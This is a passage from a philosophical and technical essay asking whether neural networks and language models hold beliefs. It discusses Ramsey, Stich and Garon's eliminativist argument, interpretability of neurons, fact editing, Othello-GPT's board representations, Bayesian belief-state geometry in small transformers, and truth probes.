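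Integration is harder to set aside, because the weak reading needs some of it. Its third condition is that behaviour should suit p being true. If the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that bears on which airport to fly to, which currency to bring and much else. A state that affects only one of these choices gives little reason to say that its content is "the tower is in Paris" rather than something narrower, just as it was unclear whether the unit in the single-job robot meant "blocked door" or "turn round". It is also unclear whose belief the state in Julesz's experiment would be, since the visual system uses it but the viewer can't use it to plan, argue or answer a question.

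A defender of the weak reading could accept that people's visual systems have beliefs that the people themselves lack. It seems better to interpret the use condition more strictly, so that a system believes p only if it can use the information in much of what it does. Researchers could measure this by altering a state and counting how many of the tasks that depend on p change accordingly. The standard would then vary with the system. A robot that only makes deliveries could meet it with a single unit that controls its route, while a language model that gives travel advice, writes code and discusses history would have to use the same information across a far wider range of tasks.

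## The view that neural networks store information in the wrong form for belief

A system could use the same information in many tasks and still be unable to keep one piece of information separate from another. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that some neural networks are like this, and that nothing in them deserves to be called a belief. (This is William Ramsey, not the Frank Ramsey who compared beliefs to maps.) They were writing mainly about people, and claimed that if a certain form of connectionism (the programme of explaining thought with neural networks) is right, people have no beliefs either. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument of its kind.

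### Beliefs one at a time

According to Ramsey and colleagues, everyday psychology takes beliefs to have three features, which they call "propositional modularity":

- Functional discreteness: a person can gain or lose a single belief while the rest stay as they were.
- Semantic interpretability: each belief has a content, and we generalise about people by means of it. For instance, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby.
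- Causal role: a belief helps to produce behaviour and further beliefs, and it can do so on one occasion and lie idle on another.

Their example of discreteness is Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They accept that Henry must know something about cars, keys and refrigerators to have this belief at all. But once he has that background, we find it quite possible for him to lose just the one belief.

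To illustrate causal role, they imagine that a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and we assume there is a fact about which it was.

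Many older computer models of memory have all three features. In a "semantic network" (which is not a neural network), each proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else. When the program searches its memory, it activates some nodes and not others, so the programmer can see which propositions it used.

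### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues built a neural network, Network A, to do some of the same work. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They gave it sentences as strings of 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, and trained it to output 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones. Four of the sentences were:

| Proposition | Animal | Feature | Correct output |
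|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 | 1 |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | 1 |
| Dogs have scales | 11000011 | 00110000 | 0 |

The full list had ten true propositions and six false ones. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for two sentences outside the list, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

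Network A has 73 adjustable numbers: 64 weights between the inputs and the hidden units, four between the hidden units and the output, and a constant for each of the five hidden and output units. None of them encodes "Dogs have fur" alone. The last two input units, for example, are active for both fur and paws, so their weights affect the answers about both. Every answer also passes through the same four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition played a part in an answer.

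They then trained Network B in the same way, adding "Fish have eggs" to the list. A semantic network would have gained one node. The weights of Network B differed from those of Network A in many places, and none of these differences could be singled out as the belief that fish have eggs. Networks trained on slightly longer or shorter lists would each have different weights again. All of them would store the information that dogs have fur, but they would have nothing in common that could be described in terms of units and weights. The networks are therefore "simply a chaotically disjunctive set", whereas psychologists can generalise about people who believe that dogs have fur.

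Comparing the two networks' weights one by one exaggerates how different the networks are. Training normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same list would also end up with different weights. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, also changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. Four hidden units can be arranged in 4! = 24 orders, which gives 24 different lists of weights for the same network. The stronger part of the argument is that Network A uses the same few numbers to produce every answer.

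A neural network does not have to store information in this shared way. Somebody could build one by hand with ten hidden units, each responding to a single true proposition, so that removing a unit would remove a belief. Ramsey and colleagues accept that some networks are more like this. They restrict their argument to networks that spread each piece of information over many weights, whose hidden units do not stand for anything in particular, and that researchers propose as theories of thought itself rather than just of the hardware it runs on.

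### If the mind is such a network

When scientists replace a theory, they sometimes conclude that the things it described never existed, and sometimes only that the theory was wrong about them. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but he did not show that there were no planets. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and after Lavoisier they concluded that there was no such substance. Ramsey and colleagues say that nobody has a general rule for distinguishing these cases, so one has to judge whether anything in the new theory is similar enough to what the old one described. They find nothing in Network A that is similar enough to a belief. They therefore conclude that if networks of this sort turn out to be the best account of human memory, beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston does not. This position is called eliminativism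 about belief.

They do not argue that the mind is such a network. When critics objected that their toy networks would never scale up to thousands of propositions, or that people can learn where the keys are without massive retraining, they replied that their thesis was conditional and that they would "win by default" if its if-clause were false. Someone who is certain that people have beliefs can accept the conditional and conclude that the mind is not a network of this kind.

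For artificial networks, the argument doesn't depend on how human brains work. If belief requires propositional modularity, and a language model stores its information as Network A does, the model has no beliefs. The remaining questions are whether large networks store information as Network A does and whether belief requires propositional modularity.

Ramsey and colleagues quote the philosopher William Lycan, who expected "belief" to turn out to refer to some kind of information-bearing inner state, perhaps with only a few of the properties that common sense gives to beliefs. They object that by this standard phlogiston exists too, since we could say that it is oxygen and that earlier chemists were just very wrong about it. But oxygen does nearly the opposite of what phlogiston was supposed to do, since it combines with a burning object instead of leaving it. A state that carries information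 and guides behaviour does the main thing that beliefs are supposed to do. It looks more like the planets, which were real even though astronomers before Copernicus were wrong about how they moved.

### Looking beyond the weights

Some critics suggested that Network A might store its propositions separately in a way that nobody had noticed. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system well enough can erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they couldn't rule out separate storage in Network A, and that discovering it would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought the critics had to show that it was likely.

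Others proposed looking for beliefs in the activations instead of the weights. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues reply that stored beliefs last but these patterns do not, and that a network has only one pattern of activation at a time.

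This is a good reason not to identify stored beliefs with activations, but activations could still be active beliefs. The remark about one pattern at a time also fits Network A better than a transformer, which computes a separate vector for every token at every layer. Suppose a prompt gives a language model Clouseau's evidence about the hotel and the train. Researchers can alter the activations at the words about the hotel, the train, or both, and see whether the model still concludes that the butler is lying. If the conclusion survives either change but not both, the model could reach it from either piece of evidence alone. So Clouseau's question makes sense for active states, and researchers can test for the answer.

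Another proposal identifies a stored belief with the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern. Such a disposition can last while the pattern is absent, just as a sugar cube remains soluble while it is dry. But Ramsey and colleagues object that all of Network A's dispositions depend on the same weights, so one cannot say that the disposition concerning the train had an effect while the one concerning the hotel had none.

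Some later defenders of connectionism accept that it is a radical theory but deny that it eliminates beliefs. They argue that networks may give us a better working notion of belief, because they show how something like brain tissue could realise one. On one version of this view, a belief is the combined pattern of input and hidden activations. The hidden pattern alone may not determine which proposition it is about, and including the input helps to settle this. This strengthens the case for active beliefs, but the case for stored beliefs still depends on how separable the contents of the weights are.

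### What single neurons stand for

The units inside a language model's MLP blocks are called neurons. For years, most researchers thought these neurons largely fit Ramsey and colleagues' description of hidden units. For example, a well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore studied features instead of neurons. To find them, they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

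Several studies from 2026 suggest that this extra step is often unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing what causes a model's output takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that researchers, including Cammarata himself, had misread the original evidence for superposition. When he retrained the older image network with the same data and size but ordinary design improvements, nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

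Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in the language model Qwen3-32B and estimates that about 90% of these have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Many neurons that appear to mix concepts turn out to detect one concept that has spread. For example, one neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and on how much weight one gives to weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

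The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this with measurements on a larger model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations under study on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This matters for the argument about Network A, in which every hidden unit contributes to every answer. In the larger model, most neurons contribute little on any given run, so it makes sense to say that some are in use and others are not.

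How far this holds depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got bigger, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

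Interpretability methods can also find meanings that are not there. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that several of these methods, including probes, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and got results that seemed to reveal activity related to social emotions. Tests that go beyond labelling are therefore stronger evidence. Tigges and colleagues gave another model only their written description of a neuron, and it could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Short, meaningful descriptions of neurons in a random network would be unlikely to pass that test.

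### How a large network stores a fact

Finding a neuron for a concept does not show where a network stores a fact. In the Anthropic report *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. However, to make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, most of which stood for concepts related to the fact.

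One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John". It does so when the model is asked for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a clear meaning, but it serves two unrelated facts. Removing it to make the model forget the program could also damage the answer about the Gospel.

Ramsey and colleagues' argument concerns networks that combine distributed storage with hidden units that have no clear meaning. These language models also use distributed storage, but most of their parts can be interpreted. The results support semantic interpretability, at least for concepts. They also support causal role, since changing the neurons changes the answers, but they do not support functional discreteness.

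### Editing one fact

Fact editing is a direct test of discreteness, because it tries to do to a network what the nap did to Henry. The editing method of Meng, Bau and colleagues can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome while leaving most neighbouring facts alone, which is some evidence that facts are separable. To decide whether an edit has changed one belief and no more, though, one has to know what else ought to change. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the standard tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling:

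| Question after the edit | What should happen |
|---|---|
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | The answer changes to the new sibling's profession |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The answer changes, because Prince founded it |
| Who is the sibling of Prince, under another of his names? | The answer changes |
| What is some unrelated fact about Prince? | The answer stays the same |

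Propositional modularity is compatible with the changes in this table. When Henry learns that the keys are in the refrigerator, he may well stop believing that they are in his jacket. But propositional modularity is not compatible with changes that have no inferential connection to the edited fact.

Edits often change too little. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers notes that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome will also advise people to fly to Rome to see it. But if a prompt begins "Rome has a tower called", the edited model does not name the Eiffel Tower, whereas someone who really came to believe the tower was in Rome could. Edits can also be sensitive to wording in a way that beliefs are not, so that "cheese" and "fromage" have to be edited separately. Some edits fail completely. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language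 Models* (2026) reports that between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed a basic check, depending on the conditions.

Edits can also change too much. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, studied side effects on facts that need have nothing to do with the edited one, as when an edit about politics alters an answer about music. They gathered 11,427 facts and tested five editing methods on three models. Before any edit, they recorded the activation vector h for each fact at the last token of its subject, in one middle layer, and measured how far two facts i and j overlap by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

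overlap(i, j) = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (|hᵢ| |hⱼ|)

This is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each model, they took 1,000 pairs of facts, edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's response to the other shifted. The more two facts overlapped, the bigger the shift tended to be. The rank correlation between overlap and shift, which would be 1 if both put the pairs in the same order, was between about 0.70 and 0.92.

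At least part of the cause of the side effects lies in how the models represent facts, rather than in clumsy editing tools, because the overlap existed before any editing and predicted the damage for all five methods. Baser and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that covered a wide range of side effects, so their results do not show how common serious ones are. The three models are also small by present standards, with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights.

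Making a model forget is no easier. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Henry, by contrast, is supposed to have lost his belief about the keys, not just stopped mentioning it.

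### From a concept to a proposition

Even a neuron that responded only to the *Titanic* would not be a belief about the *Titanic*, because it could be active whether a text says that the ship sank or that it reached New York. The neuron would represent a concept, and concepts can't be true or false as beliefs are. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew which proposition it was representing, we would still have to find out whether the system believed it, wanted it, or was only supposing it.

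To represent a proposition, a network has to join concepts in the right way, because "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" involve the same three concepts. There is evidence that language models can do this. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which models mark a person and an attribute as belonging together by adding matching vectors to both, in a dedicated part of the activation space. Chalmers describes how Feng and colleagues used this to read whole propositions off a model's activations. One probe finds the names in a text, another finds the countries, and a third matches each name to its country, which yields statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The method covers only kinds of statement that the researchers chose in advance, and it reads what a model has taken from its prompt, not what it has stored. Other researchers look for a truth direction, which might help to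 separate what a model accepts from what it merely represents.

Neural networks may store propositions in the connections between neurons. Ramsey and colleagues themselves allowed that if two units each stand for a feature, a strong positive connection from one to the other could represent the proposition that where the first feature is present, so is the second. When they wrote, few trained networks seemed to have such units. If most neurons in a language model do stand for one main thing, then a path from neurons for the Eiffel Tower to neurons for Paris is a reasonable candidate for the stored belief that the tower is in Paris. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several such paths, which fits the spare routes that Hochman and colleagues discovered. A stored fact would then be a set of paths, some of them running through neurons that other facts use too.

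### Whether beliefs have to be separate

If belief requires full functional discreteness, these results make it doubtful that language models have beliefs. But people may not meet that standard either. Chalmers points out that anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Someone who believes that Paris is in France would also believe that Paris is in France or Rome is in Peru. No brain can store all of these beliefs separately, so at least some beliefs must not be stored as separate items. A map likewise represents distances without storing each one separately, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions philosophers who think that both networks and people may represent the world in a form unlike sentences. No one has removed a single belief from a human brain to see whether the rest remained, and our confidence about what Henry believes comes from what he says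 and does after his nap.

The weak reading does not require a belief to have a part of the network to itself. One can define a suitable stored state even for Network A. Let W be its list of 73 numbers, and let B(p) be the set of all such lists for which the network's output on p is above 0.9:

B(p) = {W : output for p > 0.9}

Storing p as true means having weights in B(p). The weights of networks A and B are both in the set for "Dogs have fur", so the networks share a property that can't be seen by comparing their weights. The sets for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" overlap but are not identical, so storing one proposition is a different state from storing the other, even when the same weights store both. An engineer who edits a fact looks for a small change to W that takes it out of one of these sets and keeps it in the others.

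Ramsey and colleagues would answer that a set of possible weights cannot play a part in one inference and no part in another, as Clouseau's belief about the hotel can. That seems right for Network A. A defender of the weak reading has to accept that we can say what such a network has stored but not which stored item produced a given answer. In a large language model, researchers may sometimes be able to tell, because they can switch off one path and see whether the output changes. Where two facts share most of their neurons, "the model said this because it believed that" may mean nothing more precise than that the output would have been different if the weights had been outside the set.

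## Whether small networks carry and use information about their surroundings

Researchers often cannot tell what a large language model's internal states ought to match, because nobody can list everything its training text was about. With a small network, they can choose the surroundings. If the network is trained only on a board game, they can compute the position after every move and compare it with the activations. If a random process with known probabilities produces the input, they can calculate how confident an ideal observer would be at each step. Small networks are therefore the cleanest test of the weak reading, because researchers can check information, use and fit separately.

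### A board game learned from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move's legality therefore depends on the current colours of discs that may have flipped several times. The network received only a list of moves, such as F5, D6, C3, and had to predict a legal next move. Its input did not include the rules or a picture of the board, or specify which squares are neighbours.

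After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any of the games that open at C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read off whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes got about 1.7% of squares wrong, whereas similar probes on a network with random weights got about 26% wrong. But these probes were small neural networks themselves, and a short program can work out the board from the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe, rather than the model, might have computed the board. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it could compute much less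 of the board itself, but Li and colleagues' linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong.

The linear probes failed because of how the researchers had labelled the discs. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move, and linear probes then worked well. These labels suit the task because the network predicts moves for both players in turn, and a black disc helps only one of them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the result against a demanding baseline, the board as it would look if discs never flipped. A linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.99 and recovered 92% of what the flips add, so the network clearly carries information about the board.

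To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe reported that one chosen square had changed, for example from white to black. They had to repeat the edit in several successive layers, because the next layer sometimes restored the original colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. The averages over 1,000 cases of each kind were:

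| Edited position | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Could arise in a game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Could never arise in a game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

These results show fit as well as use, since the predictions changed to moves that suited the edited board. The positions that could never arise provide especially strong evidence, because the network can't have memorized which moves to predict there.

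A network can also carry information that it doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even a one-layer Othello network encodes the board linearly, but that only deeper networks use the board to make predictions. Some researchers would still say that the one-layer network has a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that recent work has converged on defining a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. That definition requires only that the information be present, so it is easier to meet than the weak reading of belief.

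The finding holds for more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### Rules of thumb and incoherent maps

Othello-GPT seems to rely partly on a collection of separate rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who found that many of the network's neurons follow explicit if-then rules. Some neurons in the middle layers detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal, and interventions confirmed that the network uses these neurons to predict those moves. A rule for tracking colours might be that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4 and C4 now belong to that player. This rule would often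 be right, but it would fail when the move had trapped discs only in another direction.

A patchwork of this kind is compatible with belief on the weak reading, which depends on what a state carries and does, not on how the network computes it. People also use rules of thumb to work out where things are. The edits show that Othello-GPT's predictions depend on a representation of the board, which its rules compute from the list of moves. If the rules led straight from the moves to the predictions, there would be no belief about the board. The patchwork could still make the network's beliefs less coherent, since separate rules can conflict or leave gaps.

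Vafa and colleagues designed two tests of coherence in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). According to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), one checks whether a model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state, and the other checks whether it distinguishes histories that leave different possibilities open. For instance, a model should allow the same onward journeys after two taxi routes that end at the same junction. Vafa and colleagues found that a model can give good taxi directions even though its implied map is incoherent, but that such a model is fragile when there are detours.

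A model like this could still have beliefs about particular streets, much as a commuter can know one route well and have a muddled idea of the rest of the city. But its good directions would not show that it had a map, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes may also wrongly indicate that a world model is sound. Vafa and colleagues' tests apply only to worlds with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them, so they suit board games and street maps better than most subjects people write about.

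### Credences about a hidden state

In Othello, the list of moves determines the position, so one could describe Othello-GPT's representation of the board as a summary of its input. Often, though, the evidence doesn't settle the facts, as when a doctor can observe a patient's symptoms but not the disease. The best one can do then is hold suitable credences and revise them as evidence comes in.

Suppose a machine is always in one of two hidden states, A or B, and prints a 1 or a 0 at each step. It prints a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B. An observer starts with a credence of 0.5 in each state and sees a 1. By Bayes' rule, the observer's credence that the machine was in state A should become

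P(A | 1) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

The machine may now change state. If each state persists with probability 0.9, the credence that it will be in A at the next step is

0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 0.68

If the machine then prints another 1, the credence that it was in A when it printed that digit rises to about 0.85. If it prints a 0 instead, the credence falls to about 0.38. A network that learns to predict the machine's output as well as possible needs something equivalent to these credences, because the probability of the next digit depends on them.

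Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on the output of such processes. They call an ideal observer's credences a "belief state", a technical term that does not imply that the network believes anything. One of their processes had three hidden states, so the observer's three credences, which add up to 1, can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal credence in all three. Each new token moves the point, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

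At the layer Shai and colleagues studied, each of the network's activations was a list of 64 numbers. When they fitted a linear map from these activations to the triangle, the same fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, and it became clearer as the network trained. When they shuffled the credences among the sequences, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

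In this process, the probabilities of the next token are closely related to the credences, so the activations might have encoded only those probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore used another process, which generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it does help predict the third. The distances between the network's activations for different sequences closely matched the distances between the ideal credences, with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains, from 0 to 1). For next-token probabilities, the R² was only 0.31. So the network carried information that would become useful only later, though Shai and colleagues had to combine activations from all its layers to find it.

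They acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the network uses the credences to carry out Bayesian updating. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a one-layer transformer arrives at these credences. Exact updating goes step by step, but attention handles the earlier tokens in parallel, adding a separate correction for each one that is smaller for more distant tokens. If the machine in the example prints two 1s, the later 1 would add 0.23 to the starting credence of 0.5 and the earlier one would add 0.18, for a total of 0.91 instead of the correct 0.85. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the pattern after the attention step matched the one such sums produce. They found the correct pattern only after the MLP that follows.

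Showing that the output depends on the hidden state takes an intervention. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states, then replaced an activation with the average activation for a chosen state. If the network uses this information, its predictions should move toward the probabilities that are correct for that state. The table gives the average mismatch between the two (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match):

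| How clearly tokens reveal the state | No replacement | Chosen state inserted | Wrong state inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Moderately | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Barely | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

In the first two rows, only the right activation brings the predictions closer to the correct ones, which is evidence of both use and fit. In the last row, the state X inserts makes almost no difference. The four states there print nearly the same mix of tokens, so information about the state would hardly improve the predictions anyway.

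In the same experiments, a linear probe recovered the ideal credences well from the trained networks, with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93, but it did about equally well on untrained networks. A plain record of the last four tokens did as well or better. Even a network with random weights preserves traces of its recent input, and in these processes recent input is a good guide to the ideal credences. The trained networks therefore contained the information, but the probe gave no reason to think that training had put it there.

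Others have looked for similar credences in more natural settings. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while pushing its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the current one occasionally changed to a neighbour. A transformer trained from scratch on this text learned to track the current direction, and its activations predicted an ideal observer's credences with an R² of 0.49. However, a control network trained on text where the direction jumped at random reached 0.41, so learning the order of the ring explains only a small part of the result. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies credences in ordinary pretrained language models and tests them with interventions, though so far only for numerical input.

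### Learning to predict rewards

The networks above learned to predict their next input, so one might expect them to track whatever produces it. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, gave their networks a narrower task, which was to estimate value, meaning the total reward to expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less. The training adjusted a network whenever its estimate V disagreed with what happened next:

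error = reward + γ × V(next step) − V(this step)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this formula mentions hidden states.

The tasks came from experiments with mice, in which a reward followed an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. In one version, 10% of trials had no reward. No signal marked these trials, so an ideal observer would have to infer from the wait that no reward was coming. Its credence in this should be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.18, at the point when half of all delivered rewards would have arrived, and about 0.69 when 95% would have arrived.

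Each network had 50 units and was recurrent, so its activity at each step depended on both the new input and its activity at the previous step. Hennig and colleagues calculated an ideal observer's credences over 25 hidden states, which represented how far a trial had progressed, and tested how well a linear readout of the networks' activity matched them. After training, the readout explained 61% of the variation in the credences in the version where the reward always came and 67% in the version where it was sometimes missing, up from 38% and 41% before training.

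Hennig and colleagues also found that a readout could recover the credences from networks with suitable random internal weights, which they had not trained. The trained and random networks differed more clearly in how their activity changed over time. In the version with missing rewards, an ideal observer stops expecting a reward about 15 time steps after the odour. The trained networks' activity had mostly returned to its resting state by about then, while the best of the random networks took around 200 steps.

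The trained networks' value estimates closely matched an ideal observer's, so their output suited the hidden state. It is less clear that the networks used the credences to produce those estimates. Networks with only two units also estimated value accurately, although a readout recovered the credences from them much less well. A 50-unit network could therefore contain more information about the hidden states than it uses to estimate value. To find out, researchers would have to edit the activity that encodes the credences and check whether the value estimate changes to match.

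Estimating value is also a minimal kind of behaviour, since these networks took no actions. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) studied networks that learn how valuable different actions are. As the networks learned, their activity carried more information about the ideal credences that mattered for choosing well and less about the others. We would expect this from Dretske's account of how learning recruits informative states.

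Schwarcz, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference*, trained recurrent networks to decide when to act. Each trial begins in an unsafe state and becomes safe at an unpredictable moment, and only an action in the safe state earns a reward. "Go" signals always appear in the safe state but sometimes also appear in the unsafe one, and how often they do so changes without notice. The less reliable the signals are, the longer a network should wait. The networks performed nearly as well as possible, and their activity carried out updates resembling an ideal observer's. The action gives a natural standard of fit, because a network should wait until the state is safe and then act.

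### The board, or only the legal moves?

A critic can accept all these results and still dispute what the states are about. Othello-GPT uses its board only to predict moves, just as the delivery robot with a single job used its unit for only one thing. Perhaps the state that researchers describe as "the disc on E6 is black" means only "these moves may come next". The probes do recover discs that don't affect the current move, and the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained kept distinctions that didn't affect the next token. But these details can matter for later predictions, so the critic can still say that the states are only about future tokens.

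Li and colleagues also trained a copy of the network on records of championship games between people, and their best probe of that copy misclassified 9.4% of squares. The copy's activations therefore carry information about positions that people really played. This answers a related doubt, that there was no actual board because a program generated the 20 million games.

Researchers could address the doubt about content by giving the network a second task that depends on the board in a different way, such as reporting which player has more discs. They would then edit one disc and check both outputs. If both changed as the edited board requires, "the disc on E6 is black" would explain the results better than a description that mentions only legal moves. If only the predicted moves changed, the critic's narrower description would fit that network better.

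*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), the later paper by Vafa and colleagues, proposes a way to test the same thing without any editing. The method is to train a model repeatedly on small sets of new examples and examine how it generalises from them. For instance, a model of planetary orbits that has learned Newton's mechanics should tend to generalise in ways that obey those mechanics. For Othello, one could train the network on a few examples of a new question about the board, then give it two different lists of moves that end in the same position with the same player to move. A network that represents the position and uses it for the new task should answer the same way for both lists, while one that depends on rules tied to the order of the moves would often give different answers.

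## Whether language models represent what is true and act on it

Othello has 64 squares, so researchers could check what Othello-GPT represented about each one. Ordinary language models can write about almost any subject, and nobody could train a separate probe for every proposition they might believe. Many researchers have therefore looked for an internal state that marks whatever sentence the model is processing as true or false. If models have such a state, researchers could use a single probe to find out whether a model takes Paris to be in France, seven to be larger than two, or penguins to be able to fly.

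A marker of truth is harder to identify than a representation of a board or a place. "Penguins are birds" and "Seven is larger than two" have almost nothing in common except that both are true. If the true sentences in an experiment also share something else, such as a textbook style, a probe may detect that instead. It is also harder to say how a model should use the marker. If an engineer changes a marker of plurality to singular, the model should write "is" instead of "are". But if an engineer makes a model mark a true sentence as false, what it should write depends on whether it is trying to inform or deceive someone.

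The weak reading does not require a general marker of truth. The delivery robot's unit carries the information that a door is blocked, although nothing in the robot marks sentences as true. Similarly, a language model could use the information that Paris is in France whenever it plans a trip, without a state that represents truth in general. But such a marker would help distinguish the propositions a model accepts from those it merely represents.

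Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a practical reason for looking inside models. Researchers can find out whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q by offering a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can read all of a model's activations, alter any of them, and return it to exactly the same state before each question, none of which is possible with a person.

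### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Suppose researchers have a probe that seems to read off what a model takes to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether the state it reads is like a belief:

- Accuracy: on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, most of the readings should be correct.
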